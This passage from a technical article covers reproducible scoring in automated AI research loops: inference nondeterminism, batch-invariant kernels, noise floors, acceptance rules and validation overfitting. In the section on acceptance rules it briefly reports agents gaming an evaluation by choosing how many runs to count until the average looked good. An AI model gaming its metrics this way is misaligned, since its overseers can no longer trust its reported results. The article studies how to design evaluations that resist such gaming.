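| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

(The paper gives some of these zeros as figures like 5.8e-17, which is presumably rounding error in the calculation of the standard deviation itself.)

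A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 results means the best and worst configurations were at least 17 points apart. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and only the first two models write long reasoning. MATH500 has 500 problems and much smaller spreads. Swings of 9 points are unlikely when scoring short answers to a thousand questions, but they could well occur in a search loop that uses a small set of hard problems.

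With 32-bit arithmetic, rounding differences are so small that they rarely change a token. On MATH500, the first model's answers diverged between configurations for over 90% of problems in BF16 and for 2.2% in FP32. FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than BF16, was less dependable than FP32. It lowered the first model's AIME'24 spread to 5.74 points but raised the second model's to 6.00.

Full 32-bit computation roughly doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time, just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit computation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Because the arithmetic is still 32-bit, LayerCast may not save time.

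### Why server load changes the answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) disputes the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel threads finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. It quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of that explanation. If thread timing were the cause, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU should produce some variation, but the results are identical. Programmers have mostly designed the operations that a language model uses to generate text so that thread timing doesn't affect the order of addition.

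A server processes many requests together in a batch because that uses the GPU much more efficiently, and the size of each batch varies with how many people are using the server. The batch size determines how the GPU splits up its sums, as in the example with four rows. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user controls only one of those requests, so the result looks random to them.

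Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The team then replaced the GPU routines, known as kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

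Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this account, since they changed the batch size and the hardware, and either can change the order of addition without a race between threads. But Qi and colleagues found an exception when they ran one prompt repeatedly on an H100 with nothing else in the batch and still got two or three different outputs, depending on the method. Turning off a default attention routine from Nvidia's cuDNN library made the runs identical. A batch size of 1 is a good place to start testing, but it doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

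A private server doesn't help much either, because a scorer that sends a thousand questions at once creates its own traffic, and small differences in timing affect which questions share a batch. Choosing a particular batch size doesn't clearly help. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches when they changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller batches when they changed the number of GPUs.

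In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, at three levels of load. Changing the load alone changed the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Most of the changes in answers cancelled out, so accuracy ranged only from 93.71% to 94.01%, a difference of four problems. That difference is negligible for judging whether the model can do school mathematics, but a loop that keeps whatever scores higher would register it as progress.

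### Engines that ignore load, and what they cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they use a single order of addition, which can't be the fastest for every batch size. SGLang adopted the approach in the same month that Thinking Machines Lab published its post, and a builder can turn it on with one setting. vLLM, the other main open-source engine, has a similar mode. Developers have since looked for faster ways to get the same result.

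LLM-42 lets the model write at full speed, then rechecks the tokens in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to that point and continues from the checked version. Only requests that need to be repeatable go through this check. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then fills every later batch up to the same size with dummy entries, so the fast kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. BlockLock also fixes the shape, but lets prompts share a batch in rows of fixed width. Detent observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from the engine switching between them, so it fixes the choice of kernel.

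| Approach | Cost compared with the same engine's normal mode |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025) | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers (55 before improving the attention kernel) |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (September 2025) | 34% slower on average, with two of its three attention routines |
| LLM-42 (January 2026) | 3% higher median latency when 2% of requests must repeat, rising with that share |
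| CoRun (August 2026) | 32.6 ms instead of 19.4 ms for one generation step with 32 requests |
| BlockLock (November 2026) | 5 to 7% higher latency in vLLM, with four requests per batch |
| Detent (November 2026) | 4 to 17% higher latency per token |

These figures come from different models, machines and workloads, so they can't be ranked against each other. Unlike most workloads, a scorer usually needs reproducible output for every request, which is the worst case for LLM-42. When Xin and colleagues ran their own port of LLM-42 with all requests deterministic, its median latency was four to five times Detent's. They have an interest in promoting Detent, their competing system, but their port performed within about 1% of the original in most checks.

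A scorer also tends to submit all its questions at once and wait for the last answer, so total throughput matters more than the delay per request. With all 1,319 GSM8K problems in the queue, Detent's throughput was 5 to 7% below normal. CoRun also suits large submissions, because full batches need few dummy entries. With a single active request and more than 64 slots to fill, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

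SGLang's built-in mode is probably the sensible first choice for most builders. Xin and colleagues measured latencies of 1.67 to 10.3 times normal for the two engines' deterministic modes on large models across several GPUs, although the worst cases came from overloaded servers. On a small model with one GPU and all requests in the queue, SGLang's mode lowers throughput by only 14 to 17%, judging by their figures. The slowdown may soon stop mattering for some models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels for training and use, and calls the overhead of batch-invariant generation "negligible".

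All of these guarantees are narrow. Zhao and colleagues state that theirs doesn't cover other hardware, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model among GPUs, and Detent's outputs match only within one deployment. The guarantees also don't cover a candidate's own code. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), on AI agents that write GPU kernels, documents batch dependence in released kernels. The harness needs to test each candidate for batch dependence when the candidates are kernels.

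### Three standards

A builder doesn't always need identical bits. There are three reasonable standards, with very different prices.

Bitwise identity means that every rescoring gives exactly the same number. Any difference then signals a fault, so the harness can check by comparing two files. If the scorer is ordinary code that reads stored answers, bitwise identity adds almost no overhead and there is no reason to accept less. If the scorer runs a language model, the slowdown can range from about 5% extra running time to several times the normal latency, depending on the engine and the workload, and the search is tied to one type of machine. Bitwise identity is worth these drawbacks when the loop acts on small gains, when it compares scores from many hours apart, or when someone is hunting for a bug.

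A stated tolerance, such as "within 0.0005 bits per byte", suits scores that other people have to reproduce on different hardware, where they usually can't get identical bits. Bits per byte works well with a tolerance because the model reads a fixed text instead of its own output, so a rounding error at one token can't change which tokens follow. If each score may be off by 0.0005 in either direction, two equally good candidates can differ by 0.001, so the loop shouldn't act on a gain smaller than that.

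A tolerance works badly when the score depends on generated answers to a few hard questions. For the first model in Yuan and colleagues' AIME'24 test, the tolerance would have to be so wide that almost any improvement would fall within it.

The alternative in that case is to turn sampling on and average over repeated runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend this when there is enough compute, along with reporting error bars and the average answer length. For the same model in BF16, the spread of average accuracy between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Four times as many runs should only halve random error, so some of that drop was luck. With 64 runs, FP32 had a wider spread (0.7 points) than BF16, which suggests that precision matters little with enough averaging.

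Averaging means paying for 64 runs, but it is the only one of the three that works well with a commercial model behind an API, where the user can't choose the kernels or the batch. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove the variation these cause.

### Doesn't a fixed seed just hide the variation?

Suppose a candidate scores 0.71 with seed 17 but could score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.74 with other seeds. Fixing the seed makes the scorer return 0.71 every time, but it doesn't make 0.71 any more typical of the candidate. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a simulation of random events, where a run with a known seed repeats exactly but is still one draw from a distribution.

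Greedy decoding on a deterministic engine has the same weakness, because the engine uses one order of addition out of many equally correct ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen model scored 93.63% in SGLang's deterministic mode and 93.48% or 94.16% in Detent, which is also deterministic, depending on which settings Xin and colleagues had fixed. The two Detent scores differ by nine problems, more than twice the effect of load on the normal engine.

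The objection is right about what one seeded score means, but that isn't a reason for the harness to leave the seed free. If the seed is free, a drop from 0.71 to 0.69 could come from chance, a new library or a bug, and nobody can tell which. Fixing the seed on a deterministic engine rules out chance as the cause.

The way to get both is to choose a list of seeds before the search, say five, and score every candidate on all of them. The average then repeats exactly, and the five separate scores show how much depends on luck. Using the same list for every candidate doesn't give them all the same luck, because the same random numbers fall on different text. A long search can also adapt to five seeds, just as it can to one, so the final evaluation needs new ones, as in the TabICLv2 contract. (If the scorer trains the candidate, retraining with a new seed usually adds a good deal more variation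 than this.)

### Testing the scorer before the search

Before any search starts, the builder should take one stored candidate and score it many times. It's best to add one source of variation at a time, so that a failure points to its cause:

1. Score one stored set of answers ten times. This tests only the code that computes the score, and the results should match exactly.
2. Have the candidate answer the questions again, one request at a time, on an otherwise idle machine. This is the step that would catch a fault like the one in the cuDNN attention routine.
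3. Change the traffic. Shuffle the questions, vary how many run at once, mix long prompts with short ones, and run with and without the engine's cache of earlier prompts.
4. Restart the server and rebuild the environment from its files.
5. Move to another machine of the same type, and then to a different type.

If the harness caches finished scores, the builder has to turn the cache off before testing whether the scorer returns the same number for the same candidate. Otherwise the harness can return the stored score without running the scorer again, and matching numbers won't show that the scorer is deterministic.

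A builder who wants bitwise identity should expect it up to the first half of step 5. The differences on another type of machine are a starting point for choosing the tolerance to publish. The stored candidate and its score are worth keeping because rescoring the candidate later can show whether the scorer has changed.

The test should compare more than the final score. In the GSM8K experiment, 33 answers changed but accuracy hardly moved, so a check on accuracy alone could easily have passed. Comparing tokens is stricter, and comparing their probabilities is stricter still, because probabilities can shift without changing any token. Xin and colleagues compare the exact bits of the first 16 token probabilities across 26 situations, including changes in the other requests, the position in the batch and the use of the cache. SGLang's normal mode failed 5 of the 26 on the same Qwen model and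 9 on a larger Llama model.

Rare faults take many repeats to detect. If a fault shows up in a fraction p of runs, n runs will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The "New York City" answer came up in 8 of 1,000 runs. Ten runs would miss a fault that rare 92% of the time, and LMSYS's 50 trials per test would miss it 67% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes 373 runs.

Asking a few hundred different questions finds such faults faster than repeating one question hundreds of times, because the model has many more chances to reach a near-tie, especially if the answers are long. Zhao and colleagues checked CoRun with 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens of output. They also compared token probabilities, which partly compensates for the small number of prompts and short outputs, but a test that short comparing only tokens would have ended long before the 103rd token, where the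 Feynman answers split.

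## Telling a real improvement from noise

A deterministic scorer gives the same trained model the same score every time, but it doesn't remove the variation between models trained from the same recipe with different seeds.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning recipes, measured how much scores varied between training seeds, but only after drawing conclusions from single runs. It kept the data, settings, number of steps and benchmark the same, used greedy decoding, and changed only the seed, which set some of the initial weights and the order of the training data. Any spread in the scores therefore came from training. This spread was about twice as large as the error from the benchmark's limited size, which is the error researchers usually report.

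A score also has sampling error, because a validation set is only a sample. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so another 1,000 questions of the same kind could easily give 69% or 71%. Rescoring on the same questions never reveals this error. It also doesn't reveal whether the search has adapted to those questions, which is a separate problem.

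### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the spread of scores when nothing that matters has changed. To measure it, a builder runs the unchanged baseline K times with different seeds, gets scores f₁ to f_K, and computes their mean and standard deviation:

μ₀ = (f₁ + … + f_K) / K

σ = √( Σ (f_i − μ₀)² / (K − 1) )

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives five scores for one unchanged configuration on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles: 33.47, 34.44, 27.78, 32.36 and 32.22. The mean is 32.05 and the standard deviation (σ) is 2.55. Without the third run, σ would be 1.04, so five runs give only a rough estimate. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true σ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Pooling runs from several configurations gives a better estimate if they are about equally noisy. The same paper pools 27 runs of nine configurations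 and gets a σ of 1.94, with a 95% interval from 1.46 to 2.87.

A single baseline run is risky. Anyone whose only run scored 27.78 would have seen a "gain" of at least 4 points from running the same thing again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this mistake, in which one unusually low baseline score created an apparent advantage that disappeared on repetition.

Repeated runs need to vary the sources of randomness that affect the result. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes seven extra training runs to test whether earlier improvements, some as small as 0.3%, were only noise. Changing the initial weights changed the result quite a lot, while randomness later in training had little effect. Reshuffling the data but always starting from the same weights would probably have underestimated the noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against another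 shortcut, estimating noise from the variation between checkpoints of a single run.

One can also estimate noise from the search log, without extra runs. Sharon's *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes a tool that does this using the last five experiments. But those experiments test five different candidates, so the estimate includes real differences between them as well as noise.

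A noise floor measured in one project doesn't apply to another, even when both use the same unit. *AutoScientists* (2026), which ran a team of agents on the autoresearch task, measured a noise floor of 0.001 bits per byte. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, trained a different small language model and got a pooled noise floor of 0.038. The noise for their individual recipes ranged from 0.011 to 0.112, so a candidate can be much noisier than the baseline.

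Some agents measure the noise unprompted. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), agents tried to train a small language model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. The instructions included a noise estimate that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs clustered near the top of the results. Stronger models may be more careful, so this doesn't prove that measuring the noise caused the better results.

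### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose an agent makes N changes and none of them has any effect. Each score is then the true value plus an error. Let X₁ to X_N be the errors, counted so that positive means better, and assume that each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The loop reports the candidate with the largest error, M. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tX₁)] + … + E[e^(tX_N)] = N·e^(t²σ²/2)

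The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential function curves upward. The second holds because one term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the whole sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

This bound holds even if the errors are related to each other. If they are independent, numerical integration gives the exact average:

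| Worthless changes | Average error of the best, exact | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, the best of 100 worthless changes will appear to improve the score by about 0.0025. Testing another 900 adds only 0.0007, so even a very long search can't make small noise look like a large gain.

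A search that keeps any change scoring above the previous best can seem to make progress even when no change helps. If all candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the kth score is the best so far with probability 1/k. Counting the baseline as the first score, the search will keep on average 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, of 100 worthless changes.

When the noise isn't normal, a builder can estimate the expected best from the baseline scores directly. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compare three ways to do this. Their recommended one sorts B scores from worst to best, X₍₁₎ to X₍B₎, and estimates the best of n as

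Σ X₍ᵢ₎ · [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

For the five ARC-AGI-2 scores and n = 3, this gives 33.66, which is 1.6 above their mean. The estimate tends to be slightly low because the formula can count the same run more than once among the n. An unbiased alternative varied more and led to choosing the worse of two models more often.

### The noise in a published autoresearch run

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that one of Karpathy's overnight runs in March 2026 lowered bits per byte from 0.9979 to 0.9697, an improvement of 0.0282, over 126 experiments. With the noise that *AutoScientists* measured on the same task, the best of 126 changes with no real effect would appear to gain about 0.0026. For luck alone to explain the result, the noise would need a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.011, eleven times the measured value.

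(The 0.001 comes from seven pairs of runs with different seeds. If it describes the difference within a pair, the noise of a single run is only about 0.0007. The noise may also differ on Karpathy's machine, though hardly by a factor of eleven.)

There is also evidence from outside the search. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that changes found on 12-layer models in that month's runs also helped 24-layer models and cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

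Individual steps are another matter. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2, or about 0.0014, because both runs are noisy. To detect a true gain Δ four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ²

runs. With σ = 0.001:

| Size of step | Chance that a worthless change looks at least this good | Runs needed on each side |
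|---|---|---|
| 0.0090 | Under one in a billion | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.0010 | 24% | 16 |
| 0.00042 | 38% | 89 |

The largest and smallest steps in the table are real entries from the *AutoScientists* log. Halving the batch size gained 0.0090, which is large enough to accept without a statistical test. A later change to the model's attention window gained 0.00042, and testing it properly would take 178 five-minute runs, or almost 15 hours. The agents confirmed it on a second seed, but with two independent runs of each version, the standard error is still 0.001, more than twice the gain. Better evidence for the improvement is that the model completed 2.2% more training steps in the same time.

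Improvements also tend to get smaller as a search goes on. In logs from another research system, *Rehearse* (2026) found that the share of changes that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% in the sixth and later ones. The average gain from successful changes fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. So the late entries in a log, which are often the most intricate, are usually the least certain to be real improvements.

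### How many gains survive a rerun

The 2026 measurements vary widely, and most come from loops that improve prompts or agents. Hu and Tang's figure of 4 to 39% of real improvements is near the low end and comes from loops that scored on small question sets.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested three modified coding agents that had each come first in a small screening round. The confirmation runs used new tasks, and the authors fixed the pass rule and analysis beforehand:

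| Candidate | Lead over baseline in screening (96 runs each) | Lead in confirmation | Confirmation runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 more solved | −0.35 points | 288 |
| 2 | 1 more solved | −0.39 points | 512 |
| 3 | 5 more solved | +4.10 points | 512 |

The candidate with the largest lead in screening, about 6 percentage points, turned out to be no better than the baseline. It was the best of five variants, while the other two candidates were each the best of two.

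New seeds can reverse a result too. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares ways for a model to learn from its own answers. Majority voting gained 4.0 percentage points with the first seed but lost 2.8 and 1.0 with the next two. Another method, STaR, gained 5.6 to 6.9 points with all three. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system that learns to detect faked medical images, the study's best run scored 87.0. Two repeats of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5, which lowered the configuration's average to that of a control that learned nothing. The paper calls another configuration's gain of 4.5 points "genuine", but that gain is based on two runs that differ by 5 points.

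None of these rates transfers directly to autoresearch, where the noise is small compared with the early gains. All seven improvements in the *AutoScientists* log held up on further seeds, at least by the paper's own criteria. Measuring the noise floor of each search is safer than assuming that a certain fraction of kept changes is false.

### What each acceptance rule costs

An acceptance rule sets how much evidence a candidate needs before it becomes the new starting point. The table assumes normally distributed noise with σ = 0.001, and its run counts include fresh runs of both the candidate and the current best.

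| Rule | Runs per candidate | Worthless change passes | Real gain of 0.001 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 2 | 50% | 76% |
| Improvement of at least 0.002 | 2 | 8% | 24% |
| Three runs a side, mean improvement of at least 0.0008 | 6 | 16% | 60% |
| One shared seed, improvement of at least 0.0006 | 2 | 9% | 81% |
| Eight runs, mean at least 0.0011 better than a fixed target | 8 | 0.1% | 39% |

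When Zanolini and Le ran a check of this kind on a change that only renamed a variable, the change passed 8 times in 20, roughly in line with the 50% in the first row. Comparing a change's score with the stored score of the current best saves a run and lets in fewer worthless changes, but it causes the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe.

A threshold of two noise floors, here 0.002, lets 8% of worthless changes through because both the candidate and baseline runs are noisy. It also rejects half of the changes that are truly 0.002 better. Noisier candidates are more likely to pass by chance. If the candidate's σ is 0.002 and the baseline's is still 0.001, a worthless change passes 19% of the time.

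Raising the threshold also makes the reported gains less accurate. Zanolini and Le give the average measured gain of an accepted candidate as

μ + s·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), with z = (δ − μ)/s

where μ is the true gain, s the standard deviation of the measured difference, δ the threshold, and φ and Φ the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A true gain of 0.001 shows up as 0.0016 on average if the loop accepts any improvement, and as 0.0028 if it demands 0.002. The stricter rule keeps fewer worthless changes but exaggerates the small real gains that pass.

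Shared seeds reduce the noise in a comparison. If the candidate and the current best start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, some of their random error is the same and cancels in the difference. The standard deviation of the difference becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table uses ρ = 0.9, which is optimistic for many changes. A new learning rate leaves the initial weights alone, but a wider model draws different random numbers from the same seed, so ρ may be close to zero. Agents in 42 of Prime Intellect's runs discovered that rerunning a recipe on the same seed gives much less variation than changing the seed, and several redesigned their screening to use this. A change may still help only with that seed, so it's better to use several seeds.

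The last row resembles Prime Intellect's rule for claiming a record. An agent has to train its recipe eight times, on seeds it can't change, and the mean loss must be below 3.27859, although the nominal target is 3.28. A recipe that only just reaches the target passes about once in a thousand tries, but among a hundred different recipes of that quality, there is about a 10% chance that at least one passes. The rule fixes the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments exploited the freedom to choose it. An agent that can keep adding runs until the average looks good will pass far more often than once in a thousand tries. Under this stricter rule, a recipe may also need more training steps to qualify. The baseline needed 3,290 steps, while the speedrun's public leaderboard accepted it at 3,250.

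Rerunning the final winner on fresh seeds takes little compute, because it happens once per search. Five runs each of the winner and the original baseline take 50 minutes in autoresearch. The new scores weren't used to choose the winner, so their average is free of selection bias from the seeds. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) does this with two held-out seeds and reports their average. But a final rerun only tests the whole recipe. The winner may still contain many edits that don't help, and the rerun can't recover good ideas that the loop rejected.

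### Loose search, strict confirmation

A strict acceptance rule can lose more by rejecting real improvements than it gains by keeping out false ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared eight acceptance rules over 30 repeated searches and measured the final improvement on held-out data. Taking the best scorer gained 7.04 percentage points on average, while a Bonferroni-style rule, which requires stronger evidence the more candidates the loop tests, gained 2.35. In one search, taking the best scorer accepted 14 changes, 3 of them false, and gained 7.06 points, while the Bonferroni-style rule accepted nothing. REUSE, the paper's own rule, accepted 4 changes in that search, none of them false, and gained 7.26 points. Its average over all searches was 7.02 points, so it produced a more trustworthy log than taking the best scorer but not a better final system.

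False acceptances do little damage because a worthless change is often roughly harmless, and the search can continue from it. Rejecting real gains is harmful when they are small and numerous. Suppose ten changes would each improve the score by 0.0005. With the noise in the table, a threshold of 0.002 keeps one or two of them, while accepting any improvement keeps about six. Prime Intellect saw weaker models discard small gains that didn't meet the threshold on their own, and drop families of ideas after testing them on one seed. One of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5, tested pairs of changes that were worse separately but better together. Any rule that judges changes one at a time would have rejected them.

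*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* argues for the same division that software testers use when they feed random inputs to a program: a cheap signal guides the search, and a protected check decides what counts as a discovery. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, apply it to spacecraft control. Their loop searches on single runs and labels each result as confirmed, regressed or within noise. After the search, the system reruns the top few candidates on fresh seeds, and the mean must beat the baseline by at least 2σ. The winner on their rendezvous task did so by about 15σ. (Choosing again among the top few brings back a little selection bias, which is negligible at 15σ but not at 2σ.)

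The audit then resets each of the agent's edits to its default, one at a time. On the rendezvous task, five edits mattered and four seemed to have no effect. But removing those four together made the policy worse, so Jain and Linares kept the full recipe. A rule that kept only edits shown to help individually might have discarded them.

A strict rule during the search makes more sense when people will build on each accepted change, or when someone claims that a particular change helped. Even a strict rule can't be perfect. Zanolini and Le, who study public contests that pay for improvements, prove that under normally distributed noise, any scheme that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for a change that does nothing.

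Most loops can use different standards for different candidates. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's runs screened ideas with one run, gave borderline results three, and ran eight only when their noise estimate suggested that a record was likely. After each merge, they also removed changes that had stopped helping. Sharon's tool supports a simple version of selective retesting by returning "retest" as a third verdict beside "keep" and "discard", so the loop uses its extra runs on borderline results.

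## Preventing the search from overfitting the validation set

Rerunning a winning recipe with fresh seeds shows whether it scores well reliably, but not whether it would do as well on other data, because every rerun uses the same validation examples. Each score carries a little information about those examples. The loop uses that information to choose the next candidate, a practice statisticians call adaptive reuse of the data, so later candidates can come to fit quirks of the validation set.

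### How scores reveal the answers

Suppose a validation set contains 5,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing about the subject submits random answers. Each submission scores close to 50%. If one scores below 50%, the agent swaps every yes and no in it, which lifts it above. The agent then combines all its submissions by majority vote. On average, the results are roughly:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
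|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.8% | 53% | 50% |
| 500 | 52.3% | 60% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 52.7% | 79% | 50% |

A vote among the submissions that score above 50% raises the score far more than picking the best single submission, which gains only from selection bias. Each of those submissions agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives general rates for the error in validation scores. If someone fixes k candidates before seeing any scores, the largest estimation error on n validation examples is on the order of √(log k / n). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can push the error to √(k/n). With 500 candidates and 5,000 examples, these rates are about 0.035 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

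Ordinary tuning methods show a weaker version of the effect that the guessing strategy produces. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared random search, which ignores earlier scores, with Bayesian optimisation, which uses them to choose what to try next. They ran each method 100 times on 64 datasets, with 250 configurations per run, and measured how much better each configuration did on validation data than on test data.

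The gap between a configuration's validation and test scores grew during Bayesian optimisation, whereas in random search it doesn't depend on when the configuration is tried. On one census dataset with 500 validation examples, the last configurations in the Bayesian optimisation run scored on average about 0.8 percentage points better on validation than on test, even before the best one was selected. The gap for the selected configuration was 2.2 points. Schröder and colleagues found that the gap grew significantly in 41 of 48 classification datasets but only 3 of 16 regression datasets, which surprised them.

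A larger validation set helps less with adaptation than with selection bias. The winners from Bayesian optimisation were 1.1 times as overfitted as those from random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times with 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found better configurations, so a search that overfits can be worth running as long as nobody reports its validation score as the result.

A builder can keep the search from overfitting the validation set in two ways. One is to limit what the loop learns from each score, which Ning and colleagues call "constrain-during-search". The other, "certify-after-search", is to let the loop search freely and then score the winner once on data the search never used.

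### The ladder mechanism

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm that limits feedback in machine learning competitions, where contestants keep adjusting their entries to a public leaderboard. The algorithm releases a new score only if an entry beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set step η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so contestants can't exploit small fluctuations.

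The step size η has to balance the error from adaptive reuse against the error from rounding. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a contestant can make at most about 1/η improvements, so a larger step reveals less. With n validation examples, the error from adaptive reuse is then on the order of √(1/(ηn)), ignoring logarithms, while rounding adds an error of up to η. Setting the two equal gives η³ = 1/n, so both the best step and the total error are on the order of n^(−1/3). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. For 5,000 examples, these rates are 0.058 and 0.033, ignoring constants and logarithms.

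Blum and Hardt also attacked their own system, the ladder. As the number of submissions grew, an ordinary leaderboard like that of Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, quickly became less accurate, while the ladder developed only a small bias. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were nearly the same, so honest contestants would have lost little under the ladder.

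Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, simplify the ladder for research agents by returning a single bit. Before the search, the builder fixes the maximum number of queries T and the maximum number of improvements K. Then:

1. The scorer sets the record to infinity (lower is better) and the improvement count to 0.
2. The agent submits a trained model.
3. The scorer computes the model's error on the validation set but doesn't reveal it.
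4. If the error is below the record, the scorer stores the model, updates the record, adds 1 to the count and returns 1. Otherwise it returns 0.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the agent has made T queries or K improvements.
6. The stored model is the winner.

The error bound comes from counting. Hold the training data and the agent's own random choices fixed. Everything the agent does then depends only on the bits it has received. The first bit is always 1, because any model beats a record of infinity. The model that sets the j-th record therefore depends only on which j − 1 of the other T − 1 queries were improvements. The number of possible histories is

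N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

Each history leads to one model, and in principle someone could list all these models without looking at the validation set. For any one model on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its validation error is more than ε away from its true error to 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one model on the list is at most N_j times as large. Setting that product equal to an allowed failure probability δ_j gives the margin

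ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

Bertran and colleagues work this out for 50 queries, at most 7 improvements and 5,000 validation examples. They allow a total failure probability of 5%, split equally among the seven improvements:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
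| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Because the margin depends on the square root of a logarithm, it only doubles as the number of histories rises to 14 million. If the scorer returned the full accuracy instead, each reply could take 5,001 values. The same argument for the fiftieth query would then have to cover 5,001⁴⁹ histories, and the margin would exceed 20 points.

A margin of 4.7 points is still wide. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 110,000 validation examples. In an overnight run with 100 queries and 20 improvements, the last margin on 5,000 examples would be 7.3 points. Bertran and colleagues give a tighter formula for classification that helps when accuracy is high. For a model with 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, it puts the true accuracy at most 2.5 points below the measured accuracy and at most 2.0 points above it.

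The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break. The builder has to choose T and K before the search, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrow margin invalidates the count. The error on each example has to lie between 0 and 1, which is true of right-or-wrong answers but not of bits per byte. The margin applies only to the trained model that the scorer stored, so it doesn't cover a model retrained from the same recipe with another seed. The bits also have to be the agent's only source of information about the validation set. A log file that prints the score would break the guarantee, and so would using a language model trained on the validation data.

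### How much agents lose without the score

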